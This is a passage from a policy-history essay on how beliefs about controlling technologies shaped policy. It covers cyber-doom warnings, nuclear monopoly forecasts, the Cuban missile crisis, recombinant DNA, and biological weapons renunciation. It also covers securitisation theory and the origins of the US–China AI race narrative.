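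No cyberattack in those years caused damage on the scale of Pearl Harbor. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* uses military history and the sociology of disasters to argue that cyber-doom scenarios are unrealistic. He treats them as the latest expression of an old Western fear of technology out of control.

The warnings may have prevented the disaster by making people protect their networks. If so, places with weaker protection should have suffered one. Ukraine is the best test, because hackers linked to Russia attacked its power grid in 2015 and 2016, and the outages lasted hours rather than weeks. A much worse attack could still happen, but the predictions over two decades that one was imminent went beyond the evidence.

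Warnings about cyberattacks had less effect on law than the rhetoric suggested. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" and urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill. The Senate had blocked the bill in August, and it did so again in November. Panetta's warning did not overcome opposition to new rules for business.

The military could act with less help from Congress. The Institute for Law & AI review found that the idea of cyberspace as a domain of war helped to justify US Cyber Command. It is harder to say how much the doom stories added to budgets, because ordinary hacking, theft and espionage rose along with cybersecurity spending over these decades and would have increased spending anyway.

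Most researchers who criticise the rhetoric are more concerned that it misdirected attention. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that such warnings tend to produce fear instead of preparation and distract people from more urgent, practical work. The standard example is Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election. C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) points out that those operations showed doom scenarios were not the only cyberthreats, and perhaps not the main ones.

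Commentators still used the phrase "cyber-Pearl Harbor" for the theft of federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management and for the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which came to light in 2020. The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objects that neither caused anything like the death and destruction the comparison implies. He argues that a real cyber-Pearl Harbor would be impossible to miss, whereas both breaches were quiet thefts of information.

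The argument that doom stories distracted officials from protecting the election is plausible, but the evidence for it relies mostly on hindsight. To show that this happened, a historian would need to find officials who considered protecting campaigns and parties from hackers but chose to protect power grids instead. Officials might have overlooked election interference even without the comparisons to Pearl Harbor, because they hadn't seen it on that scale in America.

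A public warning can also reach people who want to cause the harm. In a memo on a computer that journalists obtained in Kabul in 2001, an al-Qaeda leader reportedly wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only because its American enemies kept expressing concern about them. This is the clearest known case of an attention hazard, though it rests on one man's account of why the group became interested.

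## How have beliefs about control shaped policy on earlier technologies?

The American officials who had overestimated Germany's atomic project later underestimated the Soviet one. They thought they could control who possessed the bomb for much longer than they did. Policy on nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and biological weapons also depended on beliefs about control over their operation and direction.

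### Possession: the atomic "secret"

After Hiroshima, Americans talked about the "secret" of the atomic bomb as if it were a formula that someone could lock in a safe. Decisions about demobilisation, military deployments and diplomacy depended on how long the secret would last. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collects guesses about how long that would be, including three that General Groves gave in three months. The years below are calculated from the forecasters' words.

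| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952–1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 1950–1965 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About 1947 |
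| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| The CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Groves had told the Senate it would take at least four times as long. According to War on the Rocks, President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" build one.

Groves was the only person who knew about every part of the Manhattan Project, and Gordin finds that people with access to more secret information tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Groves had secretly cornered 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Gordin thinks he was right about the obstacles, since shortages of ore and factories slowed the Soviets more than the physics did. But Stalin could strip factories from occupied Europe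 and force an impoverished population to go without, and uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once governments started looking for it. Groves also seems to have left Soviet spies out of his estimates, although he knew more about them than the other forecasters did.

Some forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get an atomic bomb suited the forecaster's interests. The US Air Force, which would deliver any American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy expected a long wait. Many people predicted it would take five years and were still saying "five years" years later, so the date they predicted kept getting later. Few of them specified whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. Gordin points out that predicting the Soviet bomb was easier than predicting when AGI will arrive, because it concerned one rival and a device the Americans had already built.

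Belief in the secret of the atomic bomb directly affected American law. Wellerstein recounts in *Liminal 1946* (2013) that legislators working on the Atomic Energy Act raised the penalty for espionage involving "restricted data" to life imprisonment or death. Soviet agents had already obtained much of the bomb's design by then.

Other insiders never expected the monopoly to last. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant predicted an American and British lead of three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The lead lasted just over four. They concluded that only international agreements could provide security, and their thinking influenced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a government report finished in March 1946 that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped. The report accepts that international control would end the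 monopoly sooner, but adds that the monopoly "will inevitably disappear" anyway.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues proposed an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make atomic weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy explains that the plan relied more on this ownership than on inspections. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history, the plan focused on uranium because Oppenheimer believed that control had to rest on something other than secrecy, and nobody could build a bomb without uranium, however much they knew. Groves also saw uranium as the bottleneck, but he thought it would preserve an American monopoly, while Oppenheimer wanted to use it to create an international one. American controls on AI chips similarly rely on a scarce input, because knowledge is hard to contain.

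Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch changed the proposal because he wanted penalties for violations settled in advance and wanted the United States to keep its small stockpile for the time being. The Soviet Union answered with a plan to ban and destroy the bombs first and work out inspections later. It abstained when a UN commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946, and the plan went no further. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control made between July 1944 and June 1946, none of which governments put into effect.

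A more accurate forecast of the length of America's nuclear monopoly would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. A government that expects to be alone with the bomb for 15 years can hold out for better terms, and Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that Groves told the Senate America should keep making bombs until there was a workable international policy. But Groves also sat with Bush and Conant on the committee that endorsed the Acheson–Lilienthal report, although his forecast and theirs were more than ten years apart. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he had little reason to accept a plan that left America with the only bombs.

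The false forecasts made the Soviet test a shock. Truman now knew that America couldn't keep the atomic bomb to itself, and four months after announcing the test, he ordered work on a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb.

### Operation: who was in control in October 1962?

In a nuclear crisis, leaders need operational control of their forces as well as their weapons. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that overconfidence in the controllability of nuclear weapons is dangerous. He links this overconfidence to failures to learn from past crises, above all the Cuban missile crisis, and finds that some of its causes are especially acute in France. The outcome of a crisis is a poor guide to how well leaders controlled it. Leaders who avoid a war by luck but credit their own skill may take the same risk again.

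On 27 October 1962, American warships near Cuba dropped depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to signal it to surface. According to Nautilus, two of the three senior officers aboard thought it was a full-scale attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused, and the submarine surfaced.

Officials in Washington thought the signal was safe. Three days earlier, Defense Secretary McNamara had told Kennedy that the Navy would use practice charges too weak to damage a submarine, and the Navy sent Moscow an explanation of the signals. Kennedy and his advisers didn't know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and the explanation apparently never reached the crew. McNamara was right that the charges wouldn't damage the hull, but he couldn't control how the officers inside would interpret them. Former Secretary of State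 Dean Acheson later attributed the peaceful end of the crisis to "plain dumb luck".

The torpedo story relies heavily on what one officer recalled decades later, and other Soviet submariners have questioned it. In a study for Chatham House, Unal and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that experts disagree about which incidents were really close calls, but note that human judgement has often averted disaster. Bennett adds that secrecy makes every list of close calls biased and incomplete, and that the true number is presumably higher than the public one.

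Doubts about whether nuclear weapons could be controlled changed policy, but they didn't lead the United States or the Soviet Union to give up its weapons. In June 1962, before the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. These measures reduced the risk of an unintended war and made it easier to justify keeping the weapons.

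Some strategists saw a use for incomplete control. In Thomas Schelling's theory of brinkmanship, a threat can frighten a rival because neither side can be sure of stopping what follows. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, count accidents and problems of self-control among the sources of this risk. A leader who relies on this risk must be confident of staying just short of disaster. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, warns that many leaders of newer nuclear powers have few institutions to restrain them if they are overconfident.

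### Direction: is a technology ever inevitable?

Someone who calls a technology inevitable is denying that people can control its direction. A government that believes this has no reason to try to stop the technology, which can help make the claim true. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

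Believing that a technology will inevitably spread doesn't always lead to a race. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued for an agreement on the grounds that atomic knowledge was bound to spread.

Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states and companies have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but says many need much more investigation. A case shows restraint only if somebody could have built the technology and expected to gain from it. Early electric cars, for example, don't show restraint, because they lost to petrol cars when batteries were poor.

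In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for instance, might escape and infect people. Because they doubted that the experiments could be done safely, they tried to limit which ones were done, and researchers generally complied.

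In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA with precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, but considered some experiments still too dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued rules for its grant-holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

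The pause lasted about seven months, and conditions favoured it. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, many of them depended on the same funder, and a short delay did them little harm. They also had a way to regain confidence that they could use the technique safely, so nobody had to give it up for good. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the participants did not have to address the hardest question about directing the technology, which was whether rival armies would hold back too.

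### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. His officials had concluded that the weapons were hard to control and had little military use, so it is difficult to say which belief led to the decision.

In October 1969, National Security Council staff prepared a top-secret summary of the policy choices. They described biological agents as cheap and so toxic that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. But nobody could predict the effects well or be confident of confining them, even to a large target area.

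The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". They gave three reasons:

- The weapons were unreliable and hard to control.
- They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war.
- Retaliation would be slow, because a country would have to detect the attack, deliver its own agents and wait for people to fall ill.

So the officials treated poor operational control as one reason the weapons were of little use. The Defense Department recommended keeping only defensive research, and every agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services.

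The same review covered chemical weapons. Nerve agents act quickly and suit a battlefield, and officials believed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than America's. The Defense Department wanted to keep a chemical arsenal for retaliation, and Nixon agreed. The biological weapons he gave up had seemed both useless and harder to control, so comparing the two decisions can't show which reason mattered more. But the United States also kept nuclear weapons, whose fallout is hard to confine, which suggests that usefulness may have mattered more.

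To treat chemical and biological weapons differently, officials had to stop people thinking of them as one. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to drop the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) because it lumped two programmes together, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon dropped it in the first point of his decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Officials were then to speak of a chemical "warfare" programme and a biological "research" programme.

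In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker suggests that the public message that biological weapons had little military value was partly misleading. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, and American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. By renouncing them, Nixon could signal that they weren't worth the effort. On this reading, the government knew it had little control over who possessed the weapons and tried to reduce demand instead, which is the reverse of an attention hazard.

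But the National Security Council staff also dismissed the weapons' military value in a document that foreign governments weren't supposed to see, so the message wasn't merely a bluff. A very deadly weapon could still add little to the strength of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, though a country with none might value it much more.

Nixon had political reasons too. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) shows that Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because the Vietnam War was already fuelling criticism of the programmes and he expected more. The biologist Matthew Meselson gave his former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that President Johnson "couldn't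 have gotten" such a result. The weapons' low military value probably made the decision possible, and the criticism helps explain why Nixon made it in 1969.

### The Soviet Union signed and expanded

In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Britain had proposed on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

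Around the same time, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own programme, which dated from the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand it to between 1969 and 1971. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories eventually worked on the weapons under civilian cover. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the West learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, though Russian officials have since denied it.

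Soviet leaders may have disagreed with the Americans because they were judging a different technology. Nixon's officials assessed the agents that existed, whereas Soviet planners hoped that genetic engineering would create strains better suited to war. Soviet biologists, whose field had fallen behind, encouraged this hope. Zilinskas says they chose to "play the military card" to get genetic engineering established. Their promise became a requirement, much as Van Lente describes. The Soviet Union was trying to make weapons with recombinant DNA while the scientists at Asilomar were agreeing on precautions for it.

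Soviet leaders may also have doubted that America had stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* relates that in the late 1960s American agencies fed them false hints of a secret American programme, which the historians Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake". In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents in violation of Nixon's order, including 100 grams of anthrax. But the Soviet decision came before the 1975 revelation, so these suspicions can't fully explain it. The Soviet files are still closed, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not settle why the Soviet programme existed or whom it would have targeted.

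The Soviet biological weapons programme also continued for more than a decade after it lost control of an agent in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government believes that the work never stopped. According to an official compliance report quoted in The Washington Times (2025), Russia's offensive programme has "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one.

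The Soviet violation is strong evidence against relying on a treaty without inspections, but weaker evidence against Nixon's decision. His officials thought an American biological arsenal would be of little use even after a biological attack, so their case for renunciation didn't depend on the Soviet Union stopping. In the game worked through earlier, a state that values the prize this little does best to hold back whatever its rival does.

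### Which belief about control led to restraint?

These cases don't fit the grid of power and control very well. The grid pairs high power and low control with restraint, but governments that doubted their control over nuclear weapons kept them and added safeguards. The United States renounced biological weapons and helped write a treaty against them, although the grid pairs low power and low control with neglect. Governments may find it easiest to ban weapons they don't expect to need.

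When a technology seems valuable, restraint probably depends most on confidence that people can steer its development. Berg's colleagues could expect other biologists to join the pause, but Truman and Stalin had no comparable reason to trust each other over the bomb. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without such trust because he thought he was giving up so little. Doubt that one country could keep a technology to itself had less consistent effects, since it led Bush and Conant to favour an agreement and Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb.

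This is a lot to conclude from four episodes that all involved the United States and took place within about thirty years. Historians also know them well partly because they were dramatic, and a technology that officials quietly dropped would leave fewer records. Most importantly, doubts about control did not lead any government in these cases to give up a weapon it considered decisive, so the cases can't show whether such doubts would be enough to stop a race to superintelligence.

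## What changes when a technology becomes a matter of national security?

In 1946 the US Congress allowed the death penalty for atomic espionage, an extraordinary rule for a branch of physics. When officials think that national survival depends on a technology, they will often accept measures they would reject in any other field. Securitisation theory is an attempt to explain how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of survival.

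### From a warning to an exceptional measure

Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, introduced the idea in the 1990s. He set it out most fully with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main text of what scholars call the Copenhagen School. As Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, summarise it, securitisation happens in three steps:

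1. A speaker with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually the nation or the state.
2. The audience whose consent matters accepts this. The audience may be a parliament, the voters or a few generals.
3. The government takes measures that the normal rules would forbid.

A speaker who completes only the first step has attempted securitisation but not achieved it. For example, Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" in 2012, but the Senate still blocked the cybersecurity bill he supported.

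Most public issues never go through these steps. Specialists settle some with technical rules that few people notice, and politicians openly debate others, such as school funding. When an issue is securitised, debate largely stops and decisions speed up.

The size of a harm doesn't determine whether people treat it as a matter of national security. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical coal plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. If a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

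Later researchers, many of them associated with the Paris School, noticed that officials can produce the same result without a dramatic speech. Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, for example, study the ordinary work of security professionals. On this view, a technology can become a security matter through a vetting form for foreign students, a classified line in a budget or a new desk at the interior ministry. This approach explains cases the Copenhagen School would miss, but it also makes securitisation harder to define, because almost any procedure with "security" in its name might count.

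### The rival or the technology

People who call AI a threat to survival can want opposite policies, depending on whether they fear a rival state getting it first or the technology itself, whoever owns it.

| | The rival is the threat | The technology is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting | The nation | Humanity |
| Main worry about control | Possession: the wrong state will have it | Operation: nobody can make it do what they intend |
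| Measures that seem to follow | Speed, secrecy, denying the rival supplies | Joint limits, inspections, shared safety research |

If the danger is that a rival will win, every month of safety testing and every published discovery helps the rival. But if the danger is the technology itself, an accident in the rival's laboratory is a disaster for everyone, so each state has a reason to help the other be careful. In that case, restraint by one state achieves little, so both have to hold back. They also need some openness, because neither will keep to limits unless it can check that the other is doing the same.

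The best-known recent example of the first view is *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on superintelligence. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 mentions of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to AI endangering humanity. These counts show the essay's emphasis but don't refute its argument. Aschenbrenner would deny that he is neglecting the danger to humanity, because he thinks a lead in the race gives time to work on safety.

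People also combine the two views, as when they argue that a country must win because its rival would be careless. Fear of the technology can also lead to aggressive policies. A state that believed a rival's AI project could kill everyone might want to spy on it, sabotage it or bomb it, and might feel more justified in doing so than a state that only feared losing its lead.

In the United States, the first view has had more influence on policy. It produced the export controls on advanced chips, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces to the belief that China must not reach AGI first. But Trump also used it to argue against government action when he called off the signing of his AI order in May 2026, citing the lead over China as a reason to leave companies alone. This fits poorly with the Copenhagen School's theory, which expects a government that perceives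 a threat to survival to break its own rules.

### Why states rarely unite against threats to humanity

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, spent much of his career on the second kind of securitisation. In *Existential security* (2020), he proposed a security policy to protect humankind instead of a single nation, partly through mutual restraint. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, he examined why states so seldom adopt such policies. He used the term "macrosecuritisation" for presenting something as a threat to a group larger than a nation, in this case all of humanity.

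*Against Aschenbrenner* summarises Sears's thesis, which examined ten cases. Four were at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter. The other six were international control of atomic energy, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. In each failure, the great powers did not agree that humanity faced a danger that took priority over their other concerns, and they put a story about national survival ahead of the one about human survival.

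The pattern is limited evidence that the national story caused the failure, because Sears defined failure as a response by states too weak to make humanity secure. When states put their own security first, a weak common response follows almost by definition. To show causation, he would need cases where states rejected the national story and still did too little, or accepted it and did enough.

The classification is debatable too. Biological weapons count as a partial success, but Nixon gave them up largely because his officials saw little military use for them, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty while expanding its programme. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) take a stricter view, concluding that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has so far failed.

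Another explanation from Uchaev and Kvartalnov is that someone who warns that humanity may end is implicitly asking sovereign states to give up some of their independence. Policymakers who work within the state system find it easier to "eternalize" the danger, or treat it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this habit in the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate from 1987 to 1992.

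Timing makes the problem worse, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a paper in the European Journal of International Relations that builds on Sears. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they endangered humanity at all. Truman was half persuaded that they did, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had organised themselves around the weapons, which made them hard to get rid of. Deterrence may also prevent some wars but eventually lead to a much worse one, and any government can reasonably hope that the worse war won't happen during its term. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems.

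These explanations rely heavily on what people believed, but states that agree about a danger may still not trust each other to act on it. Even if the story about humanity's survival had been more moving, Stalin would still have faced a United States that had the bomb.

### Computer networks

Computer security illustrates the theory. In 1991 an American scientific board warned that terrorists might soon do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. The Copenhagen School's 1998 book still treated the Pentagon's warnings about hacking as having no wider effects. Hansen and Nissenbaum disagree, because by 2008 the warnings had led to a presidential commission, a prominent place for computer security in the new Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy and a NATO-backed centre.

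"Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School" identifies features that make warnings about computers unusually effective. One is the cascading disaster, in which a single failed network brings down banks, power and the armed forces. Nothing like it had happened, so sceptics could call it exaggerated, but nobody could prove that it wouldn't happen. Another is the link to everyday experience, which makes the disaster believable. A person whose credit card number has been stolen can easily imagine someone looting a whole bank. This link also makes ordinary users part of the problem, and FBI officials even suggested that computer owners should need a licence, as drivers do.

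The third feature is what Hansen and Nissenbaum call "technification", which means presenting a political question as one for neutral experts. Few voters or politicians can assess a claim about malicious software, and military and commercial secrecy hides much of the evidence. Experts therefore gain the authority to say how large the danger is and what to do about it, while appearing apolitical.

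All three were present in Estonia in April and May 2007. The government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, and many ethnic Russians protested. Police arrested 1,300 people, and one person died. Attackers then knocked out the websites of the president, parliament, newspapers and the two largest banks by flooding them with traffic. The defence minister called the attacks a "national security situation", and the New York Times called them the first real war in cyberspace.

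Estonia only partly persuaded its allies. It couldn't prove that the Russian state was responsible, the attackers didn't damage power or transport systems, and NATO didn't treat the incident as an attack on all its members. But NATO sent experts, and within about a year it had a cyber defence policy, a new authority to manage it and a research centre in Tallinn. NATO's mandate grew from protecting its own communications to helping protect its members' networks. The Russian minority's grievances almost disappeared from international coverage. Once officials had described the hackers as terrorists, most of the remaining questions were left to computer specialists.

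### AI in China

China's central government published a national AI plan in 2017. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders see AI as another field in which state-directed development could close the technological gap with the United States.

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that Beijing was turning AI into a security matter to mobilise a domestic audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's long-standing anxiety about falling behind in technology and the leadership's concern for the survival of its own rule made the message persuasive. Zeng thinks the strategy could backfire because inward-looking techno-nationalism may harm the AI industry it is supposed to strengthen.

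Zeng's evidence is official language, which is better evidence of how Beijing justified its policy than of what the language achieved. Some provinces and companies had made AI plans before 2017. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese AI companies also received 48% of the world's equity investment in AI that year, and Beijing's plan, which came out in July, can't explain much of that investment. Local officials and investors may simply have expected AI to make money.

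Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders fear both losing ground to the United States and losing ideological control at home. The first fear is a reason to develop AI faster, but the second is a reason to restrict it, and China introduced rules on generative AI to preserve domestic stability. A government that fears for its own authority can therefore regulate AI strictly while racing to develop it. Neither column of the table above describes such a government well, because it is protecting the regime.

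### The AI Safety Institute's new name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with freedom of speech. It would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office and work more closely with defence scientists.

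Critics saw this as abandoning people harmed by biased algorithms. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and he had a point, because it had tested models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber capabilities from the beginning. It also kept studying whether humans can control advanced AI. In July 2025 it launched an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

The new name was hardly an exceptional measure, since it gave the institute no emergency powers and companies still submitted their models voluntarily. The Paris School's version of the theory fits better, because the change consisted of new partners, a new team and a narrower list of official concerns. Ministers also emphasised the threat of people using AI to commit crimes and attacks, rather than a rival state's victory or AI escaping control. Police and intelligence agencies already know how to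 discuss crimes and attacks.

### AI companies and the armed forces

Companies have brought a larger change in who takes part. Bego (2026), in a Chatham House paper on investment in defence technology, describes the rise of "patriotic tech": commercial AI firms that increasingly work for armed forces and present themselves as serving national goals. Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have sought contracts with the US Department of Defense and allied ministries.

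Private investment in defence has grown quickly. By some estimates, venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Private defence investment of all kinds exceeded $48 billion that year. Stories about AI's power can't explain all of this growth, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also raised military budgets and showed how useful cheap drones and commercial satellites could be.

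Bego sees benefits for smaller countries, whose AI industries could grow on military spending as Silicon Valley once did. But she expects other governments to trust such companies less and to build their own systems, which could split the market into rival blocs. Governments could cite security as a reason to rescue AI companies if investors lose patience with their spending. The companies also take a risk, as Anthropic found in a dispute with the Pentagon.

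This arrangement gives companies a reason to keep saying their technology matters to national security, and ministries a reason to believe them. A general who depends on a company's model will want that company to survive, and often only the company's staff can explain the model.

### What governments gain and lose

The most obvious gain is attention. Officials who would ignore a report on software reliability will read one on national survival, and a threat can free up money and shorten delays, which a gradual problem rarely does. Some people who want faster action on climate change favour describing it as a security threat for this reason, and because conservatives tend to respect the military officers who would then speak about it. The British institute suggests that describing research on controlling AI as security work can protect it from a government that dislikes the word "safety"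 and might otherwise cut it.

When a technology becomes a matter of national security, debate about it is the first thing to suffer. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that emergency thinking favours simple, centralised solutions over slower methods that balance competing interests. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* warns that governments may use the language of national security to justify authoritarian measures. Campaigners on privacy or labour rights are easy to leave out of the discussion because they have no security clearance and little to say about how to beat a rival.

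Foreign scientists can lose even more. In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative to combat espionage and technology theft. Prosecutors charged several academics over ties to China, including the MIT engineer Gang Chen, whose case they dropped a year later. The department ended the programme in 2022, after complaints that it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin and discouraged legitimate collaboration.

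Such measures also tend to outlast the alarm. The Copenhagen School generally prefers "desecuritisation", moving an issue back into ordinary politics. Hansen and Nissenbaum add that handing an issue to technicians doesn't achieve this, because it removes the issue from political debate. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons shows that a government can reverse a military programme, but his officials considered those weapons nearly useless. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war would find it much harder to reverse a military AI programme.

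### Is the threat real?

The most serious objection to securitisation theory is that it offers no way to tell a real threat from an imaginary one. For the Copenhagen School, an issue becomes a security matter when an audience accepts that survival is at stake. By that standard, the missile gap, which never existed, and the real Soviet build-up that began a few years later are the same kind of event.

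Hansen and Nissenbaum accept this consequence. Buzan had defined "hypersecuritisation" as a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them, but Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition because calling some threats exaggerated implies that others are real and correctly described. This makes the theory unsuitable for identifying threat inflation, which requires comparing the warning with the evidence.

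Defenders of the theory can reply that it answers a different question. Intelligence can establish how many missiles a country has, but not why governments declare an emergency over one danger and only issue a leaflet about another that kills more people. This reply works as long as defenders use the theory only to explain such responses. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and recommends treating AI as a threat to humanity instead of treating China as a threat to America. That recommendation is only as good as the evidence that AI could endanger humanity, which has to come from computer science. If that evidence is weak, the more cooperative story exaggerates the threat too.

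When officials have to act before the evidence is complete, they could at least decide in advance what would end the emergency. General Groves never did this for a possible German atomic bomb.

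## How did the story of a US–China AI race arise, and what did it change?

The American story of an AI race with China has a broad version and a narrow one. In the broad version, China wants to lead the world in AI and the United States has to stay ahead. In the narrow version, the Chinese state is trying to build AGI first, and whichever country succeeds will gain a decisive strategic advantage. There is good evidence for the broad version and much less for the narrow one, but people often argue as if proving the broad version also proved the narrow one.

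### China's 2017 plan and the first warnings

China's national AI plan of July 2017 aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China, and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

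Washington was already becoming more hostile to China for other reasons. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that American presidents since Nixon had expected trade to make China more liberal, but Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. So people who warned of an AI race were talking to officials who already saw China as a rival.

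That November, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their five-page paper about the race. They feared that talk of a race, or a real one, could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, but they did not measure whether this was happening. They also explored other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration. They accepted, though, that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

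Technology companies soon used the story to resist regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limiting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites his notes for the hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* claims that industry has used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation since the mid-2010s, which would make the tactic slightly older than China's plan.

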